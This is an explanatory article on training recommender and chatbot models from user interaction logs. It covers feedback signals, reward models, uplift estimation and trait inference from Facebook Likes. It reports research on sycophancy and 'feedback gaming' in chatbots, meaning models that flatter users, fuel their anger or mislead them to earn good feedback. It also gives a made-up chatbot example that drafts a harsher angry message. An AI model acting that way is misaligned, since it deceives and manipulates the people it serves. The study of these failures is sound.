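# Training AI on user interaction logs, and what engagement data teaches models about persuasion

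## What do interaction logs record, and what are they used to train?

An interaction log records what a system showed a person, in what context, and what the person did next. Shops, social networks, advertisers, streaming services and chatbot companies keep these logs and use them to train machine-learning models, which are programs with many internal numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit past data. Some of these models predict what a person will click or buy. Others are the language models behind chatbots, which some companies now tune using people's reactions to the text the models write. Whether a company may do this without asking its users depends on the law and its own policies.

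*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) represents a logged event as r = (u, i, τ), where u is a user, i is an item and τ holds the action, time and context. The three rows below are made-up examples of typical events.

| | Online shop | Social feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and time | user 48213, 9 March, 21:14 | user 7706, 9 March, 07:52 | user 3190, 9 March, 23:40 |
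| Context | searched for "kettle" on a phone; third visit this week | opened the app from a notification | nine earlier turns about a quarrel with a sister; now asks whether to send an angry message |
| What the system showed | steel kettle, £34, top of the page, label "only 3 left" | 45-second video of a street argument, from an account the user does not follow | a reply that takes the user's side and offers a draft of the message |
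| Implicit feedback | clicked after 4 seconds, bought 6 minutes later | watched 41 seconds, opened the comments | asked for a harsher draft, came back the next day |
| Explicit feedback | five stars, nine days later | tapped "not interested" | thumbs-up |

Most items a system shows get no response, and a full log records those too. If the shop shows the kettle to 2,000 people and 60 of them click, its click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item was shown, is 3 per cent. CTR is one measure of *engagement*, the general term for measured use of a product. Other measures include likes, session length and retention, which is whether people come back. Each company chooses its own definition of retention. For Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, count users as retained if they are active between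 the eighth and the fourteenth day after first using it.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that somebody else interprets as a judgement, though the user may not have meant it as one. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but much scarcer. In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released about eleven months of records from a million users of the Russian music service Yandex.Music. The records contain 4.65 billion listens, 89 million likes and 11.6 million dislikes. That is roughly 400 listens for every dislike, so a developer has to guess most of what users dislike from their behaviour.

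It is hard to infer preferences from these logs. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click can be an accident and a purchase can be a present for someone else. A person who did not click on an item may never have seen it. Skips and fast scrolling are plentiful, but *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) lists inattention and circumstance, as well as dislike, as reasons for them. Signs of interest can also mislead. In the feed row above, the user watched almost the whole video and then asked for no more like it, so it is unclear which action reflects their preference.

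The Yandex data are unusual in flagging, for each event, whether the user found the track independently or the service recommended it. Recommendations account for 48.74 per cent of the listens, so nearly half of this record of what people play also reflects what the service chose to show them.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between implicit and explicit feedback. Han and colleagues call a heart that a user taps on a chatbot's answer "implicit". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also classes likes as implicit and reserves "explicit" for answers to questionnaires. It is more useful to classify feedback by whether the user means to pass judgement. People who linger on a page usually don't, but people who tap a heart or a like do, so both hearts and likes are explicit by this test.

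The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is even less clear in conversation, because people react to a chatbot in words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 real conversations. Some users rephrased the request, some told the model it was wrong (with or without a correction), some asked for missing detail, and a few offered praise. In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of what users wrote contained such feedback, nearly all of it negative. Liu and colleagues class all of it as implicit, though a typed "great job" is about as deliberate as a thumbs-up. They also noticed that users tend to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so even a plain compliment can be a poor guide to quality. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses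 reactions that people hardly know they are giving, such as mouse movements, gaze and reading time, to infer which of two answers they prefer.

### Models that rank

A ranking model takes a user, a context and a candidate item and estimates the probability of some action. To train one for clicks, developers run it over past rows and adjust it to reduce a penalty,

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

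where p is the model's estimate and y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. A confident wrong estimate costs a great deal. Over many similar rows the total penalty is lowest when p equals the share of them that ended in a click, so if 30 of 1,000 such people clicked, the best estimate is 0.03. Nothing in the formula refers to why they clicked. Advertisers fit the same kind of model to their own records; one public set, the Criteo click logs, runs to 4 billion entries by the count of Ploshkin and colleagues.

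A feed needs more than one such estimate. The code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, published for its "For You" feed contains a model that takes in a user's engagement history and predicts 15 different actions for each candidate post. Eleven of them are signs of interest, among them liking, replying, clicking and dwelling on the post. The other four are rejections: "not interested", block, mute and report. The system then adds the predictions up,

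score = Σ wₐ × P(a),

with a weight wₐ for each action a and negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting, and puts the highest scores on top.

The probabilities come from the log, but the company chooses the weights to reflect what it wants, and these can matter as much as the predictions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a document accompanying the company's 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose one post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and another has 2 per cent and 4 per cent. Counting only those two actions, the first scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32 and the second 0.02 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.10. The second post scores higher because its greater chance of a reply outweighs its smaller chance of a like. Outsiders can seldom check these details. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where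 the 2025 version of the code depends on models, lists or settings that X had not released.

### Models that write

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. Its training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers adjust it to predict each next fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model is fluent but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model that had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and finally the calendar of 2009.

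Two further stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT, turn such a model into a chatbot. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on good answers written by people or other models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

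The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on past judgements or behaviour. In the classic recipe, paid raters look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and training adjusts those numbers so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits the raters' choices. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Once the reward model exists, it can rate millions of answers that no human ever sees. Lambert stresses that this is now only one part of the work. Where a program can check the answer, as with much mathematics and code, developers can reward correctness directly. Learned preferences govern what no program can check, such as tone and style, and that is where interaction logs come in.

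*User-feedback training* uses logged feedback from a product's own users in place of ratings from paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists its attractions for a developer: the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the model can adapt to each person. But the data are awkward to use, because they are usually a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down with no second answer for comparison.

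In Meta's project, Han and colleagues built each training example from up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user had tapped a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get a heart, so the team built a set of a million examples in which a tenth had one. They then trained a small language model, with its text output replaced by a classifier, to estimate the probability of a heart. They also considered other signals, including whether the user keeps chatting and whether they return the next day. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on what users write next instead of button taps.

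Meta's reward model is, in effect, a ranking model for sentences, since it estimates the probability of an action, as X's feed does. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model can write whatever raises the score. Companies are also combining the two kinds of system. X now ranks posts with a model adapted from its chatbot, Grok, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and ads.

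If people reward agreement, a model trained on their feedback will tend to agree with them. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their own interests. Flattery is the mild form. OpenAI's description also covers validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which is similar to the behaviour in the chatbot row above. Williams and colleagues use *feedback gaming* for the wider pattern of a model earning good feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it.

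### Persuasion and manipulation

The most developed vocabulary for that kind of influence by language models comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use *persuasion* for any communication that shapes a belief or an action and that the listener could in principle resist. This excludes coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. They divide persuasion into two kinds of output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does. *Rational persuasion* relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways also likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

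El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by how the influence works on its target. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also consider the system, and describe four features without combining them into a single definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. A feed that gets more reward when users are predictable has an incentive to make them predictable, although it may never learn how. A system has *intent* if one can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. This criterion is meant to exclude accidents and implies nothing about consciousness, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm*, on one proposal they review, means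 that the person would have been better off without the action, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise and what counts as better.

The two accounts disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) goes further and defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss covertness but don't make it a condition, and there is a good case for that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, many shoppers know exactly what labels like the shop's "only 3 left" are for and hurry anyway. If the label is false, it misrepresents information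 even to shoppers who are generally suspicious of shops.

A true label is harder to classify, because it states a relevant fact and also plays on the fear of missing out. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, citing a fitness coach who gives sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Carroll and colleagues collect harder cases. A new default on an organ-donor form changes how many people register, mostly through inertia, and many would call the result good. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets work on emotion and tell smokers nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Neither account settles all of these cases, partly because any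 verdict on harm depends on contested values, but they share a workable definition of manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

The shop's log does not record whether there really were three kettles left, or whether the buyer would have wanted one without the label. The purchase is equally consistent with a buyer who needed a kettle and found a good one, and with one who was still undecided and panicked. A model that predicts purchases can gain accuracy from both patterns without having to distinguish them. The central difficulty with training on such data is that a log shows what people did after seeing something, so a model fitted to it may learn what they like, what prompts them to act, or both. Separating the two requires a comparison with similar shoppers who saw the kettle without the label. This comparison would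 give the label's *uplift*, the difference it makes to the probability of a sale.

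## How does a model infer preferences from clicks and purchases?

### From a log to a probability

The classic method, *matrix factorisation*, gives every user and every item a *vector*, a short list of numbers. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the user and item vectors together reproduce the clicks in the log.

Suppose that a reader has the vector u = (0.8, −0.5) and an article has v = (1.0, 0.4). The model multiplies the numbers pair by pair, adds up the results, and adds a baseline b, here −3, because most people click on very little:

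s = u · v + b = (0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.5 × 0.4) − 3 = −2.4.

The logistic function then turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s) = 1 / (1 + e^2.4) ≈ 0.083.

The model therefore expects a click about one time in twelve. Under the penalty from the previous section, a click would cost it 2.49 and no click would cost 0.09. To reduce the penalty, each training step changes the vectors by

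u ← u + η(y − p)v and v ← v + η(y − p)u,

where y is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and η is a small step size. If the reader clicks and η is 0.1, the vectors become (0.89, −0.46) and (1.07, 0.35), and the predicted probability rises to 9.9 per cent. If the reader does not click, the vectors move the opposite way by about an eleventh as much, since the model expected that outcome.

After millions of such steps, people who click on the same things have similar vectors. If some of them click on an item, the model can predict that the others will too, without any information about what the item is or why they liked it.

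### Predicting the next event

Representing each user with a single vector averages everything the person has done and ignores the order of events. Someone who compared tents for a week and then bought one probably wants a sleeping mat next, not a second tent. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) argues for this reason that click models with long histories should outperform models that treat past behaviour as an unordered collection of features. Many newer systems use a *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, which calculates how much each event in a history matters for interpreting the others. Some developers train it like a language model, with purchases in place of fragments of text.

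Visa's model is one of these. As Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe in *TREASURE*, it goes through a card's transactions in order and at each step predicts sixteen attributes of the next one, including the merchant, the city, the type of business and the amount. To predict the merchant, it summarises the history so far as a vector h and compares that with a vector v for every merchant m:

P(m) = e^(h·vₘ) / Σₖ e^(h·vₖ).

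Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants, so calculating the sum in the denominator takes a lot of computation. During training, the team therefore compares the true merchant with a random sample of 1,024 others. On a month of payments not used in training, the model's top prediction was correct 14.2 per cent of the time for the next merchant and 43.4 per cent for the type of business. A version trained to predict only merchants was correct about the next merchant 12.5 per cent of the time, so learning where and how much people spend also helps to predict whom they pay. The merchant vectors reflect some of the structure of the economy. For example, drug stores lie close to grocery stores, and British merchants lie between those of North America and continental Europe.

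The British bank Revolut instead trains its model to fill gaps in customers' histories. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a customer's history, sometimes an entire event, and the model reconstructs them from what came before and after. The team then adapts the trained model to separate tasks, such as predicting who will default on a loan, or which customers who abandoned a loan application will open a message meant to bring them back.

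*TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn model that learns directly from clicks and *conversions*, the actions a business hopes will follow a click. The model compresses up to 180 days of a person's activity into a memory. For each item LinkedIn might show, it then draws on the most relevant parts of that memory, so the same history can count differently for different items.

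| | Records | Parameters (the numbers training adjusts) | Measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues (Visa) | about 6 billion payments by 30 million cardholders | not stated; three transformer layers | detection of abnormal payments 111% better than the system in use; merchant recommendations 104% better than with vectors trained for that task alone |
| Ostroukhov and colleagues (Revolut) | 24 billion banking and app events from 26 million users | up to 1 billion | against earlier models: loan default +130%, opening a message +79%, profitable customers +2% |
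| Xu and colleagues (LinkedIn) | up to 180 days of activity per user | about 0.1 billion, plus 0.3 billion in lookup tables | click-through rate +6.02%, conversions +4.45%, daily active users +0.26% |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable. LinkedIn's come from a live experiment that randomly assigned users to the new or old model, whereas Visa and Revolut tested their models on past records. Revolut's figures also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The 130 per cent gain is on a score that focuses on finding the rare customers who default. The same model gained 12.4 per cent on a more common score, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar idea gave the Brazilian bank Nubank a much smaller gain of 1.25 per cent in predicting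 default, without adding new sources of data. Larger models don't always help. *CADENCE* (2026) points out that Revolut's modest gain in predicting repeat subscription payments hardly changed as the model grew a hundredfold.

LinkedIn's new model increased clicks by 6 per cent but daily users by only a quarter of one per cent. It was much better at finding things people would click on, but had little effect on how many came back.

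These models are small compared with chatbots because they have to be fast. LinkedIn allows less than 50 milliseconds to score between 500 and 1,200 candidates. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large language model typically needs hundreds of milliseconds, so Microsoft's Bing Ads uses one with 671 billion parameters offline. It writes profiles of users from their logged behaviour and judges whether an advertisement suits a search. For example, if someone searches for a cheap hotel in Paris, an advertisement for a luxury hotel there matches the city but not the price. Bing wants such judgements in addition to clicks partly because clicks depend on which advertisements the ranking system showed.

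### Correcting for what people never saw

People can only click on items they are shown. LinkedIn's model scores hundreds of candidates for each request, but only the few that the person sees produce training data. The log therefore reflects both people's tastes and the earlier system's predictions of them, which is called *exposure bias*. Because LinkedIn retrains its model every day, each version learns largely from reactions to items that earlier versions selected.

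A model that predicts the next event is especially prone to this problem, because in many logs the next event is whatever the recommender played. Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, therefore split the task in two for a music service. One part of their model estimates P(item | history, context), and so learns to imitate both the old recommender and people's own searching and browsing. The other estimates P(feedback | history, context, item), which is how the person will react once a track is playing. Earlier models that predicted only the next track a person would like did not separate the chance of being shown from the chance of being liked. The team trained models of up to a billion parameters and deployed a smaller one, which raised listening time by 2.26 per cent and the likelihood of a like by 6.37 per cent.

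Even with this split, the logs show reactions only to tracks that people heard. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a problem of causal inference. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) explains the comparison with medicine, where a doctor learns how patients responded to the drug they took, but not how they would have responded to the others. The remedy in both fields is *inverse propensity weighting*. It estimates each case's *propensity*, the probability that the case ends up in the records, and weights each recorded case by the inverse of that probability, so that cases that were unlikely to appear count for more.

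Suppose that a news site logs 1,000 visits. It shows article P in 900 of them and gets 90 clicks, and it shows article Q in the other 100 and gets 20 clicks. Raw counts favour P by 90 to 20. But P had a 0.9 chance of being shown and Q only 0.1, so the weighted totals are

P: 90 / 0.9 = 100 and Q: 20 / 0.1 = 200.

These are estimates of how many clicks each article would have received if the site had shown it on every visit, and the estimate for Q is twice as high.

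In this simple case, comparing click-through rates (10 per cent against 20) gives the same answer. The weights become more useful when a system shows an item to some people more than to others. Suppose that Q is about football and that 200 of the 1,000 visits come from football fans. The site showed Q on 80 of the fans' visits and 20 of the remaining 800, and got 18 clicks from fans and 2 from everyone else. A fan's click now counts 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and anyone else's counts 1 / 0.025 = 40, which gives

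18 × 2.5 + 2 × 40 = 125.

If both groups click on P at the same rate, P stays at 100. Q is still higher, but the earlier estimate of 200 was much too high because the site had mostly shown Q to the people most likely to want it.

The same weights can go into training. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) writes the corrected loss as

L = (1/N) Σ δ(u, i) / p(u, i),

where N is the number of all possible pairs of user and item, δ is the model's error on a pair, p is the pair's propensity, and the sum covers only the pairs in the log. Each pair has a probability p of being in the log and counts δ/p if it is, so on average it contributes p × δ/p = δ. The expected total is the error the model would have if the log contained every pair.

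This proof assumes that developers know the propensities, but *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) argues that in practice they often can't. A company can make part of its selection random and record the probabilities, but an outsider with only the finished log has to estimate them. The method can also be unstable. In the football example, two clicks account for 80 of the total of 125, and one more click from a non-fan would raise the total to 165. Items with no chance of being shown leave no data to reweight.

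### Impulse and considered choice

Knowing every propensity exactly would still not reveal why people clicked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

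Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive. With probability p, the item on the screen appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise *system 2*, which deliberates and looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and every item takes time that would be worth W if spent on something else. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q.

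Without system 1, the average session would last 1/(1 − q) items and each would be worth v − W, so a longer session would mean a happier user. System 1 adds an average of p/(1 − p) items after the user has had enough, and each of these wastes W. It follows that the average net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user wants five items, looks at six and gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Suppose the platform then changes its feed and the average session grows to seven items. If the new posts are more worthwhile, so that the user now wants six of them (q = 5/6), the benefit rises to 2. If they are only harder to look away from (p = 2/3), the benefit falls to 0.5. An experiment that measured only session length could not distinguish these cases. If the platform keeps making posts harder to look away from until p reaches 0.75, the benefit drops to −0.5,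 and System 2, which also decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. Engagement would climb until heavy users suddenly quit.

The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, and its only mistake is to assume that people want whatever they consume. But the model is theoretical, and it assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. It can't show how much of an actual feed is like chips, which people consume on impulse, and how much is like salad, which they would choose on reflection.

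Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested for such a gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of people's own choices about whom to follow. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see more like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

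The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like these (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
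| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet Milli's participants only slightly preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less. These results support a specific complaint about political content, not the broader claim that people dislike ranked feeds. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured most participants at only one moment. People's stated preferences were not especially high-minded either. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what each person had asked for, hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about the same.

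A follow-up on X suggests the gap depends on which behaviour the algorithm learns from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted were slightly negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15), and the mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

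Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given replies far more weight than likes, so its feed could be showing people more posts they object to. That explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The participants whose behaviour the team could analyse produced only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and fewer than 7 per cent were replies.

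### The case for behavioural data

Companies still have good reasons to rely on behaviour. Every visit produces data, whereas few people answer surveys, and Milli and colleagues note that this shortage makes survey answers harder to predict and optimise. Surveys also have their own biases. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, because statements can be poor predictors of behaviour and respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who asks for less political anger may sincerely want that, or may say so only because it sounds respectable.

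People also misreport what they do and misjudge what they see. The X users in the study by Epstein and colleagues, for example, thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. Training on behaviour can also increase deliberate approval as well as consumption. When Khrylchenko and colleagues introduced their music model, likes went up by a larger percentage than listening time. A like can be impulsive, but it is stronger evidence of approval than a few extra minutes of listening.

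Records of real choices can also be used to test how well a model understands particular people. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at Microsoft from six interactive stories written by a language model. At each turning point, the player chooses what happens next, usually from four options. The researchers recruited 8,167 unpaid players through an Xbox programme for volunteer testers and logged 44,226 choices, along with the options each player turned down. The test was to predict the last fifth of each player's choices.

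| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.4% |
| GPT-5, given the story and the options | 30.9% |
| GPT-5, also given the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| Always pick the most popular option | 36.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 37.7% |

GPT-5, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, did worse than both a rule that ignores the individual and the simple vector method from the start of this section. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5 because the two best methods had trained on other players' choices in the same stories. GPT-5 had only the text and the player's short history, since the average player tried only 1.4 of the six games. Stronger language models have appeared since, but a more capable model made little difference within the study. With the player's history included, GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4o by only 0.3 percentage points, while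 adding that history improved GPT-5's result by 3.3 points.

The vector method learned little about individual players. It was right 38.9 per cent of the time when it had seen a player's earlier choices in the same game, but only 29.1 per cent when it had seen their choices from other games, so a player's choices in one game were a poor predictor of their choices in another. Among people who played two or more games, predicting the most popular option worked slightly better than the personalised predictions. Most of these methods' predictive power came from data on what other players had chosen.

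## Can logs show who is open to persuasion, and by what?

Predicting what people will do next doesn't reveal how much a message would change what they do. Suppose a shop can email two groups of customers and knows how often each group buys with and without the email.

| | Buys with the email | Buys without it | Uplift | Sales that 1,000 emails add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 39% | 1 point | 10 |
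| Group B | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 80 |

A model that predicts purchases ranks group A first because its members buy far more often. But nearly all of them would have bought anyway, so emailing group B adds eight times as many sales as emailing group A.

Large advertising systems also rely on predicted outcomes. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the auction that decides which ad a Facebook or Instagram user sees. The auction combines each advertiser's bid with the predicted probability that the ad will bring the result the advertiser wants, such as a click or a purchase. In the shop's case, this prediction would be 40 per cent for group A and 12 per cent for group B. Both figures would include purchases that would have happened without the ad.

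### Estimating uplift

Let Y(1) be what a person does after getting the message and Y(0) what the same person would do without it, with 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. For people with recorded characteristics x, such as age or past purchases, the uplift is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E stands for the average. In the example, τ is 0.01 for group A and 0.08 for group B.

A person's *susceptibility* to the message is the difference Y(1) − Y(0) for that person. No log contains it, because each person either gets the message or doesn't. Trying the same person with and without the message in turn doesn't solve the problem, since someone who got the email last week has already read it and may already own the kettle. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) therefore calls a truly individual effect "fundamentally unobservable". Models instead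 estimate an average over people who share the same recorded characteristics.

An average effect doesn't show how many people an email persuaded. Of every 100 people in group B, 4 would buy without the email and 12 would buy with it. The email might persuade 8 people and make no difference to the rest, or it might persuade 12 and put off the 4 who would have bought anyway. The purchase records would look the same in both cases.

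Group averages become measurable if the shop decides at random who gets the email. The people who get it then resemble those who don't, apart from chance differences, so

τ(x) = E[Y | email, X = x] − E[Y | no email, X = x],

and the shop can calculate both terms from its log. Without random assignment, a shop that emails its keenest customers will find that emailed customers buy more, even if nobody opens the emails. This is why, as *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) explains, most uplift methods assume data from randomised experiments. Companies call such experiments *A/B tests*, but a test of two versions of an email shows only which version does better. To measure the uplift of either, the shop also needs a group that gets no email.

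The *T-learner* is a simple way to estimate τ(x). It fits one ordinary purchase model to the people who got the message and another to the people who didn't, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. When the difference is small, the errors in the two predictions can exceed it. With 1,000 people from group B in each arm of the experiment, the estimated uplift is 8 points with a margin of error of about 2.4. For group A it is 1 point with a margin of about 4.3, so the estimate can't establish that the email helps. Reducing that margin to one point would take more than 18,000 people in each arm. Estimating an effect therefore takes much more data than predicting an outcome, especially when the effect is small.

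A more recent method, the *causal forest*, finds the groups automatically. It consists of many decision trees, each of which divides people by a series of questions, such as whether they visited the shop this month. Unlike an ordinary tree, which separates buyers from non-buyers, a causal tree separates people whom the message affects a lot from those it affects little. Using the same data to choose the groups and measure the effects would exaggerate the effects, because the tree would pick groups in which the difference happened to look large. An "honest" tree therefore uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to measure the uplift in each. The forest averages the trees' results and gives a margin of error for each estimate.

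*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) applies such methods to 13.98 million records from the advertising company Criteo. In that data set, 85 per cent of people were in the treatment group, which leaves a T-learner with much less data for its model of the control group. Since nobody can check a predicted uplift against one person's true uplift, researchers test the ranking. They go down the list from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest, keep a running total of the extra sales, and compare it with the running total for a random order. The *Qini coefficient* measures the area between the two curves. If the shop has 1,000 customers in each group and can send 1,000 emails, ranking by uplift adds 80 sales, a random choice adds about 45, and ranking by predicted purchases adds 10.

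Advertising platforms can run the necessary experiments at a large scale. Meta offers advertisers *lift tests*, in which a randomly chosen control group can't see the campaign. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, explain that the ad auction runs as usual for these users, but if the campaign's ad wins, Meta shows them the runner-up instead. They compared the two groups in 3,204 lift tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers in the vector that Meta uses to represent each user when ranking ads. Only 0.16 per cent of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, so the comparisons are sound. But each test measures the uplift for the audience that Meta's algorithm selected, which may differ from the uplift for people in general.

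### What Likes reveal about people

The characteristics in x can be things people haven't disclosed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and posts they had marked with a "Like" button. They had an average of 170 Likes each. Many had also taken personality or intelligence tests or answered surveys through a Facebook app.

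The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed each row into 100 numbers or fewer, much as matrix factorisation does, and used regression to predict each trait from those numbers. They tested every prediction on users whose data had not been used to fit the regression.

| Trait | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
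| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | 60% |
| Openness to experience | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | r = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | r = 0.17 |

The percentages are the chance of correctly telling apart two people, one from each group, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Identifying members of a rare group is much harder. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the model's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 80 per cent of gay men also flags about 20 per cent of straight men. Because there are far more straight men, only about 15 per cent of the men flagged are gay.

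The most informative Likes often had no obvious link to the trait they predicted. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so most of the evidence came from popular Likes such as "Britney Spears", each of which revealed only a little. People therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding the pages that name it.

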